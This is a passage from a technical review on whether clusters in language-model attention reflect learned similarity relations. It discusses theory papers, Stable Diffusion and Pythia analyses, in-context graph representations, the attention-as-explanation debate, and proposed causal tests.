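This rescaling makes the test invalid for GPT-2. The first row of a causal matrix has only one nonzero entry, which must become 1. The rest of the first column must then be 0, which leaves only one nonzero entry in the second row, and the same happens in each later row. The only causal matrix whose rows and columns all sum to 1 is therefore the identity, in which no token attends to another, and the procedure pushes every causal attention matrix towards this graph without links. Untrained GPT-2 large accordingly had a $\lambda_2$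 of about 0.000 and the same apparent grouping as the trained model in every head, and the claim about GPT-2 was withdrawn from the post.

Training made a clear difference in ALBERT, which has no causal mask. All heads of the untrained version mixed tokens freely, with $\lambda_2$ at about 0.97, while some heads of the trained version had values below 0.3. The architecture alone made ALBERT's hidden states alike but did not divide its attention into groups. This is the post's most direct evidence for the fourth premise, but the untrained value of 0.97 must come from the first few layers, because the post counts only layers with an effective rank of at least 10 and untrained ALBERT falls below that almost immediately. Any network with small random weights would also give this result because its attention is nearly uniform, so the comparison partly measures how sharp attention is.

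In the models without a causal mask, layers with more HDBSCAN clusters tended to have lower $\lambda_2$. The post calls attention and the clusters two sides of the same phenomenon, but doesn't report how strong the correlation is. Two counts can also rise together even when the groups being counted have different members. A better test would compare the members of attention clusters with those of hidden-state clusters in each layer.

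### Training that acts near the last layers

Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026) add training to the particle model in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*. They keep the attention weights fixed and train only the feed-forward parts to reduce the loss at the last layer, with a penalty on large weights. If the feed-forward parts move tokens apart in an early layer, attention tends to pull them back together, so moving them apart near the last layer incurs a smaller penalty.

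Let $\Delta(t)$ measure how far the tokens are from the fully clustered state at depth $t$, in a network of total depth $T$. For sufficiently deep networks with the best possible feed-forward weights, Isobe and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta(t) \le C\left(e^{-at} + e^{-a(T-t)}\right),$$

where $C$ and $a$ are positive constants that do not depend on the depth. The first term is large only near the input and the second only near the output. The tokens cluster early, stay together through the middle layers and can separate again shortly before the end. In simulations with 64 tokens, this pattern appeared in all 20 runs at the standard settings, and making the network deeper lengthened only the middle phase.

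The result suggests that clusters in intermediate layers could survive training because removing them there would be wasteful, rather than because they help with the task. It also resembles the number-list experiment, where blocks appeared in the middle layers and other patterns replaced them in the last. But the clustered state in the theorem is a single cluster, which cannot correspond to two groups of numbers. The model also adds random noise to the tokens' movements and starts from tokens that already lean towards a cluster. Isobe and colleagues did not measure any pretrained model and do not claim to explain one.

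Their account also differs from that of *Part 1*, in which trained GPT-2 large keeps most tokens apart throughout the network. Training may explain the difference, since attention can learn to avoid the clustering that the feed-forward parts would otherwise have to undo.

### An attention layer that learns the groups

Maulen-Soto, Boyer and Marion (2025), in *Attention-based clustering*, prove that training can teach attention which items belong together, even without labels. Their tokens come from two bell-shaped clouds of equal size, whose centres are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The layer has two heads without a softmax. Each head uses a single vector $\mu$ for both queries and keys, and its output for token $i$ in a list of $L$ tokens is

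$$\frac{2\lambda}{L}\sum_k (x_i \cdot \mu)(\mu \cdot x_k)\,x_k,$$

where $\lambda$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $\mu$ is the centre of one cloud, the product in front of $x_k$ is close to 1 when both tokens belong to that cloud and close to 0 when they belong to different ones. The head then returns roughly the average of the token's own group.

Training minimises the squared distance between each token and the sum of the two heads' outputs. Maulen-Soto and colleagues prove that gradient descent makes the two vectors converge to the two centres, up to a change of sign that does not affect the output. The proof requires starting points that one could choose only by knowing the centres. In their experiments, each head learned a mixture of both centres from other starting points, and separating the centres required an additional penalty.

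This mixing may not matter for a layer's overall attention. When the clouds shrink to points, the optimality conditions imply that the two heads' products sum to 1 within groups and 0 between them, however the centres are divided between the heads. An analyst could then find perfect blocks in the combined heads even if neither head represented just one group.

The learned query-key matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so it measures similarity in the strict sense. It treats tokens as alike in a specific respect, which is their direction in the plane of the two centres. In this setting, blocks in attention would result from a learned similarity relation. The theorem shows that this is possible, although a linear layer trained directly to reproduce points is very different from a language model trained to predict text.

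The same paper also studies an attention layer with no training. When every list has its own pair of centres, two fixed vectors are of little use, so Maulen-Soto and colleagues replace the query-key matrix with the identity. For a very long list, this layer multiplies the part of a token in the plane of the two centres by $\lambda(1+2\sigma^2)$ and the rest by $2\lambda\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of each cloud. At $\sigma = 0.3$, the factors are $1.18\lambda$ and $0.18\lambda$. The layer removes most of the variation irrelevant to the groups and brings tokens closer to their own centre.

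An untrained layer can therefore help recover the correct groups if the vectors it receives already separate them by dot product. It would do worse if the tokens varied more along other directions than along the one that distinguishes the groups. For example, an untrained layer given photographs of cats and dogs might sort them by colour if colour dominated their vectors, while a trained query-key matrix could give more weight to species.

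### Groups that random weights cannot produce

Clusters alone are weak evidence of learning, because averaging, random similarities and a shared direction can all produce them. Clusters that match particular groups are better evidence, but only to the extent that they match more closely than clusters in an untrained control. The number-list experiment had no such control.

A network with ordinary random weights is a weak control, since its attention may be too close to uniform to show blocks. Scaling up its logits until its attention is as concentrated as the trained model's would make the comparison fairer. A second control could keep the trained token vectors but replace the query-key matrices with identity matrices. If its blocks matched the groups as well as the trained model's do, the learned similarity would be in the token vectors, and the trained query-key matrices would have added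 nothing to it.

In a network with random token vectors, "cat" is no more similar to "dog" than to "hammer". If each word is a single token and the order is irregular, blocks that consistently separate animals from tools would therefore be very hard to explain without training. Numbers are less suitable test items because they can share tokens. A control for number lists could give every number its own random token vector and leave the positions and the rest of the prompt unchanged.

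## Different similarity relations in one model

A network compares tokens in more than one way, so the groups in its attention may be only one grouping among several, even if training produced them. The fifth premise holds only if the other comparisons give the same groups or there is a good reason to prefer attention.

### Four ways to compare two tokens

The attention weight $a_{ij}$ compares the query of one token with the key of another. One can also compare the tokens' values, $v_i$ and $v_j$. If these point in similar directions, the head passes on similar information from both tokens. A third method compares the hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$, usually by cosine similarity. A fourth is to change the model's parts slightly, for example one attention head at a time, and record how the loss on each token responds. Two tokens are then alike if the same changes affect their losses in the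 same way.

Suppose a prompt lists an orange cat, a white dog, an orange dog and a white cat, in that order, with one token for each. Let the hidden states have three components, for colour (±3), species (±2) and half of the list (±1):

$$\text{orange cat} = (3,2,1), \quad \text{white dog} = (-3,-2,1), \quad \text{orange dog} = (3,-2,-1), \quad \text{white cat} = (-3,2,-1).$$

Two animals of the same colour have a cosine similarity of 0.29, and all other pairs have negative similarities. Let a head use the third component as both query and key, and the second as the value. Its values are equal for animals of the same species. After the rescaling and symmetrisation described earlier, attention links the first two animals with strength 0.50 and the last two with 0.88, and no other link exceeds 0.16. Suppose also that another head copies from earlier items, and that weakening it makes every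 animal harder to predict except the first, which has nothing before it to copy.

| Comparison | Groups |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | {orange cat, white dog}, {orange dog, white cat} |
| Values | {orange cat, white cat}, {white dog, orange dog} |
| Hidden states | {orange cat, orange dog}, {white dog, white cat} |
| Effects of changing parts | {orange cat}, {white dog, orange dog, white cat} |

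Each grouping correctly describes the same model reading the same list. An analyst who looked only at attention would conclude that the model ignores both colour and species.

### Layout and identity in an image generator

The clearest real example comes from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Its attention layers compare locations within an image. In *Deciphering ‘What’ and ‘Where’ Visual Pathways*, Zhang, Yunis and Maire (2024) added noise to photographs, ran the model on them and recorded the queries, keys and values at every location.

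They then built two kinds of graph whose points are locations in many photographs. In the query-key graph, the strength of the link between two locations is the dot product of the query at one and the key at the other, after scaling both to length 1. In the value graph, it is the dot product of the two locations' values, scaled the same way. For each location, they kept only the ten strongest links within its own photograph and the ten strongest to other photographs.

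Seven attention layers gave seven graphs of each kind. Instead of clustering each graph separately, Zhang and colleagues searched for a single set of coordinates $X$ that suits all seven, by maximising the average of

$$X^{\top} D^{-1} A X,$$

where $A$ is a graph's affinity matrix and $D$ contains its degrees. Since the normalised Laplacian is $I - D^{-1}A$, its smallest eigenvalues correspond to the largest eigenvalues of $D^{-1}A$, so the search approximates ordinary spectral clustering. The graphs were too large for an exact solution, so the researchers improved $X$ step by step on batches of 160 photographs. K-means then sorted the locations into 27 clusters, the number of categories in the labelled data.

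The query-key coordinates mostly followed layout. In street scenes, they separated buildings, cars and people on the left from those on the right. The value coordinates grouped trees with trees and vehicles with vehicles, wherever they appeared in the image. The table compares the two graphs. Overlap is the area shared by a cluster and a labelled category, divided by the total area covered by either. It is averaged over categories and given in percent.

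| | Query-key graph | Value graph |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with categories, everyday photographs (COCO) | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| Overlap with categories, street scenes (Cityscapes) | 10.9 | 16.2 |
| Overlap with categories split into left and right | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Error when predicting location (lower is better) | 19.5 | 43.1 |

The division is a matter of degree. Predicting location from the true category labels alone gives an error of 72.0, so the value graph still contains a good deal of information about position. Under a stricter scoring rule that matches each cluster with a different category, the value graph's advantage remains large on everyday photographs but shrinks on street scenes, to 11.4 against 9.7.

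Within a single photograph, the query-key links of Stable Diffusion also recovered objects well, with an overlap of 82% on a standard set of labelled images when each region was given its best-fitting label. An object in one photograph is usually in one place, so grouping by location and grouping by identity give similar regions, and the difference appears only when the graph spans many photographs. A prompt that lists one group before the other creates the same ambiguity between position and identity.

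The result may not carry over to text. The comparison across photographs covers only Stable Diffusion, and it uses scaled dot products between images that never attend to each other when the model runs, so these links are not attention weights. Neighbouring locations in a photograph also tend to show the same thing, which makes them useful for removing noise. In text, the relevant word may be hundreds of tokens back, and duplicate-token heads find it by matching content through their queries and keys.

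If a Llama model showed the same division, the architecture could be partly responsible, because rotary position embedding acts on queries and keys but not on values. An experiment on text could present the same lists of numbers with the items in several orders, then cluster both the value vectors and the attention weights. If the same numbers clustered together by value vector in every order, while the attention clusters changed with the order, the division would hold for language models too.

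### Prominent tokens

Different language models give very similar amounts of attention to the same tokens. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) compared 67 models on 850 documents in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*. For each head and each token, they averaged the attention the token receives from all positions and multiplied that average by the length of the vector the head writes from that token. Summing these products over all heads gives the token's share of the model's total.

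After removing the average effect of position, they found a rank correlation of 0.87 between one model's shares and the consensus of the others. The correlation with the consensus on a different document was 0.02. They propose that models with similar predictions must depend on the input in similar ways. They prove a version of this for how strongly the output reacts to small changes in each token, assuming the models are smooth in certain ways. They link this sensitivity to attention only through measurements, with a correlation of 0.64 in one small Qwen model.

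This agreement is not evidence of a shared similarity relation. Averaging over the attending tokens discards which tokens attend to which, so two tokens with equal shares of attention may have nothing else in common. The agreement may even make attention clusters from different models look more alike than the underlying comparisons are, because a prominent token has strong links in all of them.

Maiorca and colleagues also added up the numbers for each head instead of each token. A head's share of the total hardly depended on the document. The shares from one document had a correlation of 0.95 with the same model's average over its other documents. Between models with different architectures, the correlation was only 0.37. They measured this second correlation over ten bands of depth because individual heads in one model have no counterparts in another.

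Each head's attention weights sum to one for every attending token, even though some heads write longer vectors than others. When an analyst averages the weights across a layer's heads, a head that barely changes the hidden states counts as much as one that changes them a lot. The average may then show a similarity relation that has little effect on the layer's output.

### Tokens that depend on the same parts of the model

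Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, group tokens by the effects of changing the model's parts. Their main subject is Pythia-14M, a very small language model, and their data are 780,000 tokens, each with the text before it. They sample many slightly altered versions of the trained weights and measure how each attention head's contribution varies together with the loss on each token. For head $C$ and a token $y$ that follows the text $x$, the susceptibility is

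$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big].$$

Here $w$ stands for the altered weights, $\phi_C$ is a quantity measured on the head, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on the token, and $L$ is the average loss over all text. Subtracting $L$ removes changes that make the whole model better or worse. A token's susceptibilities for all heads form a vector, and two tokens are alike if their vectors are close.

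The researchers linked each token to its nearest neighbours in this space and found 510 clusters by searching for sets with low conductance. Some identical tokens are in different clusters, such as asterisks that mean multiplication and asterisks that mark italics, or "00" in a time of day and "00" in a hexadecimal number. Other clusters group different tokens, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, or the letters h, u, y, o and w when they are variables after a multiplication sign.

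Comparing tokens by spelling would get both kinds of case wrong, so this grouping follows each token's role in the text. Two checks suggest that the clusters are more than accidents of one small model. Tokens from the same cluster stayed close together in larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, while random sets of tokens did not. Of the 510 clusters, 259 matched a feature found in Pythia-70M by a sparse autoencoder, which splits hidden states into many rarely active components. The match is loose, because these features can overlap while each token belongs to at most one cluster. A language model wrote the clusters' descriptions, and the researchers then reviewed them.

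These groups and attention blocks reflect different kinds of similarity. The susceptibility of "must" describes how the model predicts the word from the preceding text, while its attention weights describe what happens after the model has read it. Two words that are equally likely for the same reason can lead to quite different continuations, so even a perfect susceptibility cluster won't necessarily appear as a block in attention.

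### Hidden states that take the shape of a graph

Hidden states can reflect a similarity relation that exists only in the prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed common words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a square grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a random walk through these words, in which each word is a neighbour on the grid of the one before. For each word, they averaged the hidden states from its recent occurrences and plotted the averages along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most.

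With enough text, the plot for layer 26 showed the grid. Words that were neighbours in the prompt were close together even if their meanings were unrelated. In another test, the words formed a ring with "apple" and "orange" far apart. The two words were close together in layer 6 but almost opposite each other by layer 26, so whether the model treated them as alike within a single prompt depended on the layer.

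The most informative test used the days of the week, which already form a ring in the model's hidden states. The prompt arranged them in a new ring. In layer 21, the same vectors contained both relations. Their first two principal components still showed the ordinary week, and the third and fourth showed the new ring.

Suppose the ordinary weekday ring has radius 2 and the prompt's ring has radius 1, and that each step around the prompt's ring moves three days ahead, so Thursday is a neighbour of Monday. The squared distance between the full hidden states is then 5.5 from Monday to Tuesday and 16.0 from Monday to Thursday. In the third and fourth components alone, which hold the prompt's ring, the squared distances are 2.4 and 0.8, so Thursday is closer. Cosine similarity or k-means on the full vectors would therefore mostly reveal the ordinary week, even though the prompt's ring is also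 present. With enough text, the model's predictions followed the prompt's ring.

Park, Lee and colleagues interpret the change as the model inferring the graph and reorganising its hidden states to fit. As evidence, they report that the Dirichlet energy on the prompt's graph fell as the text grew longer and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy rose steeply. They also prove that hidden states with the lowest possible energy, apart from trivial solutions, have the Laplacian's second and third eigenvectors as their first two principal components. Spectral clustering uses the same eigenvectors.

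*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. In a random walk, each word follows one of its neighbours, so previous-token heads add information about that neighbour to the word's hidden state. Averaged over many occurrences, the hidden state therefore contains a mixture of the word's neighbours. Arditi gave 16 words random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. This step alone produced a clear grid.

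The arithmetic is easiest on a large ring. If the starting vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, each word becomes

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \tfrac{1}{2}(e_{i-1} + e_{i+1}).$$

Neighbours then have a cosine similarity of 0.67, words two steps apart have 0.17, and all other pairs have 0. Local copying produces this similarity relation even though no part of the network represents the whole ring.

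Removing heads from Llama supports this account. Accuracy fell from about 90% to 30% and the grid disappeared without the 32 strongest previous-token heads, whereas removing the 32 strongest induction heads lowered accuracy to about 40% but the grid remained. Arditi concedes that mixing doesn't fully explain why the grid becomes visible only late in the text, since previous-token heads work from the start.

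The grid may still be more than a by-product. In the blog post *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) removed the three directions that contained most of the grid, and accuracy fell from 89% to 70%. Removing three random directions had no effect. Ransome also found that arranging the same words differently produced a grid in almost unrelated directions, so this model has no fixed set of directions for storing the similarities that a prompt defines.

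Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks from a grid and a ring over the same 16 words. Their plots show both shapes in separate directions, which they take as evidence against simple copying. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because it rests on plots and they don't report what Arditi's mixing step would produce for two graphs at once. The ring's normalised Dirichlet energy also rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the text grew longer, although it should have fallen if neighbours were becoming more alike.

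### Dependence on the prompt

These experiments suggest that a similarity relation can depend on both the model and the prompt, and can even change within a prompt. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) reproduced the graph-shaped hidden states in four other open models, then added a short task after the walk, such as naming the word two steps below a given one. The words' hidden states followed the grid less closely in the task's examples than during the walk. The models also did poorly on the task, reaching at most about 40% accuracy on two-step rules, though some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated the coordinates.

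The format of the prompt also matters. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, traced the path of Gemma-2-27B's hidden states from token to token and measured the angles between successive steps. When the prompt was a walk on a grid, the path became straighter as the text grew longer. In prompts made of questions and example answers, it straightened only in some parts, such as a repeated template. The angles measure the shape of the path rather than which tokens are alike, but the result suggests that a relation found in one kind of prompt may not hold in another.

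The image-clustering models described earlier could group the same pictures by colour, shape or another criterion named in the prompt. None of the studies discussed here tested whether the attention blocks among the pictures also change with the criterion.

Such a test depends on whether the request comes before or after the pictures. If it comes after, the causal mask keeps the pictures' hidden states and the attention among them the same for every request. A model that can still group the pictures by either colour or species must then be selecting the criterion at later tokens. The attention blocks among the pictures can change with the request only if the request comes first.

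A suitable list could contain two orange cats, two white cats, two orange dogs and two white dogs, in an irregular order. The prompt would begin with a request to group them by colour or by species, with the same number of tokens in both versions. Eight pairs of animals share only their colour and eight share only their species. For each request, the analyst subtracts the average attention link of the species pairs from that of the colour pairs. If the result is 0.10 after the colour request and −0.20 after the species request, the request has shifted attention by 0.30 towards the requested property. If the result is 0.10 both times, attention links the colour pairs more strongly whatever the request.

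The animals appear in the same order in both versions, so a preference for nearby items cannot cause the shift. Repeating the test with many lists and orders would show how much the shift varies. The analyst should choose the layer and heads using other lists. The test should also include a version that mentions colour in passing but asks for species, since the word "colour" alone might draw attention to colour. Placing the request last checks the software, because the shift among the animals must then be zero.

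The analyst could use the same recordings to compare values and hidden states under both requests. If the answers changed with the request while the attention blocks stayed the same, the blocks would show at most a fixed relation that need not determine the answer. If the blocks changed too, a claim about learned similarity would have to specify the request as well as the model, the layer and the comparison.

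## Whether the model uses the cluster structure

The sixth premise is that the model uses the groups in its attention. This combines three claims that need separate evidence: an analyst can read the groups from the attention matrix, the groups affect what later layers compute, and the groups determine the answer. Attention clustering is 85% accurate, compared with 74% for the model's answers, but this supports only the first claim.

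Wang and colleagues suggest that the answers are less accurate because explicit clustering tasks are probably rare in the model's training text, so pretraining did not prepare it well to write out cluster labels. The same figures would also fit a model that finds its answers without using within-group attention. For example, that attention might help the model predict the next coordinate while it reads the list but play no part when it labels the points.

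### From attention weight to output

How much a token contributes depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Token $j$ adds $a_{ij}u_j$ to the hidden state of token $i$, where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $u_j$ is token $j$'s value vector multiplied by the layer's output matrix. The added vector has length $a_{ij}|u_j|$. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2, twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

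*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) measured these lengths in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. The marker that separates two paragraphs received very large weights, but its vectors were short, so it contributed little. Across heads and passages, the marker's weight and the length of its vector had a rank correlation of −0.69. The marker's small contribution explains an earlier finding that changing its weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. For tokens other than markers, commas and full stops, the correlation was only −0.06, and the lengths within a head typically varied by about 22% around their average. Differences in length are therefore probably a minor problem for links between digits and a larger one for links to commas and brackets.

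For clusters, the direction of the vectors matters as much as their length. Take a head that gives 80% of its attention to items of the same group and 20% to items of the other group. If every item of group a contributes the vector $u_a$ and every item of group b contributes $u_b$, the head's outputs for the two groups differ by

$$(0.8u_a + 0.2u_b) - (0.2u_a + 0.8u_b) = 0.6\,(u_a - u_b).$$

The table applies this to three pairs of vectors. The attention matrix, and hence the result of spectral clustering, is the same each time.

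| $u_a$ | $u_b$ | Output for an item of a | Output for an item of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 1.6) |
| (0.02, 0) | (0, 0.02) | (0.016, 0.004) | (0.004, 0.016) |
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

In the first row, the head separates the groups clearly. In the second, the difference is a hundred times smaller and would hardly change a hidden state of length 10. In the third, the blocks have no effect, because the head would add the same vector if it spread its attention evenly.

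Even the clear difference in the first row may have no effect on later layers. If those layers respond only to the sum of the two components, which is 2 for every item, they can't distinguish the groups.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had argued about this problem before anyone clustered the attention of large language models. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) questioned the common practice of highlighting the words with the highest attention weights as the reasons for a prediction. The paper's models used a recurrent network rather than a transformer. The network read the text in both directions and produced a hidden state for each word, and a single attention layer then averaged these states for a classifier.

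They compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the word, and how much it changes when the word is left out. On film reviews, the rank correlations were only about 0.37 and 0.30. They then shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times for each text, which often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the prediction within 0.01 for classification tasks. For many texts, they found almost entirely different weights. In one negative review, the original attention highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same.

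Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network was responsible, since each hidden state can contain information from the whole text. When they replaced it with a network that processes every word separately, the first correlation rose to about 0.65 on the same reviews. Hidden states in the middle layers of a transformer also mix information from different tokens, so attention to a token there does not necessarily mean that the model depends on that token.

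Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the search for alternative weights was too permissive. It adjusted the weights freely and separately for each text, although a trained part of the network normally computes them. An average film review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to preserve a single output. They also argued that finding another possible explanation does not make the first one false.

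They proposed four tests. The first fixed all attention weights to be equal. On two news datasets, this hardly reduced the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. On one, the score fell from 0.964 to 0.960. Changing the attention on these datasets could therefore reveal little about whether attention explains the model's predictions. On medical records of diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The second test retrained the network from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies with the starting point alone. For records without diabetes, it varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights looked less remarkable.

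For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights from the original network and imposed them on a simpler one that processes each word without its context. For the fourth, they trained a complete second network to match the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. The table gives the simpler network's F1 scores with weights from several sources, including this second network.

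| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights contained useful information about which words matter, which the alternative weights usually lacked. But the fourth test also partly supported Jain and Wallace, because on long film reviews a network with very different attention reached an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide a plausible explanation of a prediction, but that researchers should hesitate to treat it as the only faithful one.

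The two sides were partly asking different questions. Training a second network tests whether the task requires a particular attention pattern, while changing an existing network's attention weights tests whether its output depends on its own pattern. The sixth premise requires this dependence. The shuffling experiment tests it more directly than the search for extreme alternatives does, though shuffled weights may be unlike any the network normally produces.

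Later work has not settled the dispute. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommended abandoning attention for methods designed to measure each input's importance. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) predicted that the dispute would not be resolved soon, and *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) still describes the direct use of attention weights as debated. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) accepts attention as a partial explanation and checks it by deleting the sentences with the highest weights. This check can show that the sentences matter, but not that they matter because of the attention they receive.

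In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention logits of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of several language models. They measured a 16 to 24% increase in attention to these tokens at a distance of five tokens. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B, seemed to get worse in Llama-3.2-3B, and changed in both directions in OPT-1.3B, with almost no net effect. Inserting commas at clause boundaries did help, so the tokens themselves matter. Dangal and Shakya infer that the tokens contribute through their hidden states rather than through the amount of attention they receive.

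The result suggests that attention should not be equated with influence, but it is preliminary. The Llama tests used only two random samples of text each, and the researchers did not check that attention changed at the longer distances where they looked for effects. The increase in attention is also surprisingly small. A constant of 2, the largest they used, multiplies a favoured token's weight relative to other tokens by about 7.4. These tokens' total share would rise by only 16 to 24% if they already received roughly four-fifths of all attention.

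### Altering a subspace of concepts

Hidden states provide stronger causal evidence that language models use relations between concepts. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama and Qwen models could name the word that matches a description. A prompt might pair "dried grape" with "raisin", give more examples, and end with a new description. With 24 examples, Llama-3.1-70B gave the right word 88% of the time.

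Xu and colleagues then looked for directions in which the hidden states of different concepts vary in the same way from layer to layer. In Llama-3.1-70B, layers 38 to 79 shared 1,180 such directions, out of 8,192 dimensions. These directions form what they call a conceptual subspace. Within it, the pattern of similarities between concepts stayed much the same when the researchers changed the examples in the prompt.

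To test whether the model uses this subspace, they spoiled the prompt by mismatching the example descriptions, the example words or the new description. At one layer, they then replaced only the part of the hidden state inside the subspace with the corresponding part from an intact prompt:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{spoiled}} + P\,(h_{\text{intact}} - h_{\text{spoiled}}),$$

where $P$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace. At the best layers, near the middle of the network, this recovered 91%, 88% and 98% of the lost log-probability of the right word, far more than with random subspaces of the same size. The logarithmic scale makes the recovery look more complete than it is. If spoiling the prompt lowers the word's probability from 0.8 to 0.001, recovering 91% of the loss brings it back only to about 0.44.

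Removing the subspace from an intact run lowered the log-probability by more than 1 at the most sensitive layers. If the logarithms are natural, this cuts the probability to less than 37% of its original value. The model could still often find the answer, apparently using information outside the subspace. Keeping only the subspace left performance nearly normal in most layers.

These tests show that information in the subspace affects the answer and can often determine it. They are weaker evidence that the model uses the similarities between concepts, because the same directions also identify the concept the model has to name. The random subspaces are also an easy baseline to beat, because a random subspace of this size contains on average about 14% of a vector's squared length, while Xu and colleagues selected theirs from directions in which concepts vary a lot.

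Another experiment came closer to testing relations. Xu and colleagues took the difference between two concepts in one prompt, rotated it with a map fitted on other concepts, and added it to the hidden state of the second concept in a prompt with other examples. A rotation preserves distances and angles, so the transfer can work only if the concepts have a similar arrangement in both prompts. Adding the rotated difference strongly shifted the prediction from the second concept's word to the first's, almost as much as adding a difference taken from the same prompt.

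They also replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output from the intact prompt. To avoid mistaking chance effects for real ones, they randomly reversed the signs of the measured effects 5,000 times and compared each head's effect with the largest that resulted. When the examples were spoiled, the heads with significant effects were mostly in layers 17 to 40, and those before about layer 38 attended mainly to the examples. When the new description was spoiled, the significant heads were mostly in layers 33 to 42 and at the end of the network.

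Heads in the middle layers help build a structure that the model uses. But replacing a head's output changes both its attention weights and the information it copies, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two matters. Xu and colleagues also measured attention from the prompt's last token, not among the examples, where blocks of similar items would appear. The effects were clearest in the largest model and may be weaker in the 8-billion-parameter model used for the number lists.

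### Removing single query-key interactions

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) developed a way to change attention more precisely. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into many simple parts, each of which responds to one direction in its input. They trained the split so that the model needs only a few parts for any given text and still works when an adversary chooses which of the others to remove.

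An attention logit is then a sum over pairs of query parts and key parts. Apart from scaling, the logit between tokens $i$ and $j$ is

$$\sum_{c,c'} (h_i \cdot r_c)\; g_{cc'}(i-j)\; (h_j \cdot r'_{c'}),$$

where $r_c$ and $r'_{c'}$ are the directions to which query part $c$ and key part $c'$ respond, and $g_{cc'}$ is the strength of their interaction at a given distance. Setting one $g_{cc'}$ to zero removes a single interaction and leaves the rest of the model intact.

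In the second layer, one pair accounts for much of the attention to recent tokens. Removing its contribution eliminated this attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong, so the interaction controls the attention pattern across several heads. The experiment measured only attention, so it does not establish whether the interaction affects the model's predictions.

Another query part shows that a model can contain readable information without always using it. This part responds strongly to verbs such as "is" and "seems" almost wherever they occur, so an analyst could detect these verbs from its activity. But the model's output usually depends on this part only if "it", "there" or a similar word came earlier, as in "there is". In "he was excited", the part is active, but removing it makes little difference because no earlier token has a key that interacts strongly with it.

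Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", with a probability of 0.586. Removing one part of an attention output matrix in the last layer made "his" the most likely word. That part receives information about gender from "princess", but the attention carrying this information comes from parts that are active on nearly every token and mostly link each token to the one before. "Lost" would therefore probably attend to "prince" about as strongly as it does to "princess". The choice between "her" and "his" depends on a distinction in the values, which clustering the attention weights would not reveal.

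### Testing attention clusters directly

To find out whether a model uses its attention clusters, researchers could weaken attention within the groups at the layers that show blocks, while keeping each token's total attention the same. For example, an item might give 30% of its attention to six earlier items of its own group, 10% to four items of the other group and 60% to the rest of the prompt. Multiplying the weights on its own group by 0.8 and those on the other group by 1.6 changes the shares to 24% and 16%, so earlier items in both groups receive 4% each on average. The list still receives 40% in total, so any effect can't come from a change in attention to a sink or to the instructions.

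The change should not affect attention among an item's own tokens, because the model needs it to read the numbers. It should also apply to all heads in these layers at once. Wang and colleagues report that most heads show similar cluster patterns, so changing a single head might have no effect because the other heads would still link the same items. In the first version of the experiment, the labels would still attend to the points.

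The researchers would then compare the model's labels before and after the change. Because the group names are interchangeable, they should count the pairs of points the model puts together or apart. They should also keep the earlier labels fixed when measuring each new one, because one changed label could otherwise alter all the labels after it.

A drop in accuracy alone would be weak evidence, since any disturbance of the middle layers might cause it. One control is to move the same amount of attention between two arbitrary sets of items, with the same sizes as the real groups and similar distances in the prompt. Another is to ask the model to repeat a particular point from the list. If weakening attention within the real groups changed the labels much more than the first control did, and the model could still repeat the points, the labels would depend on that attention.

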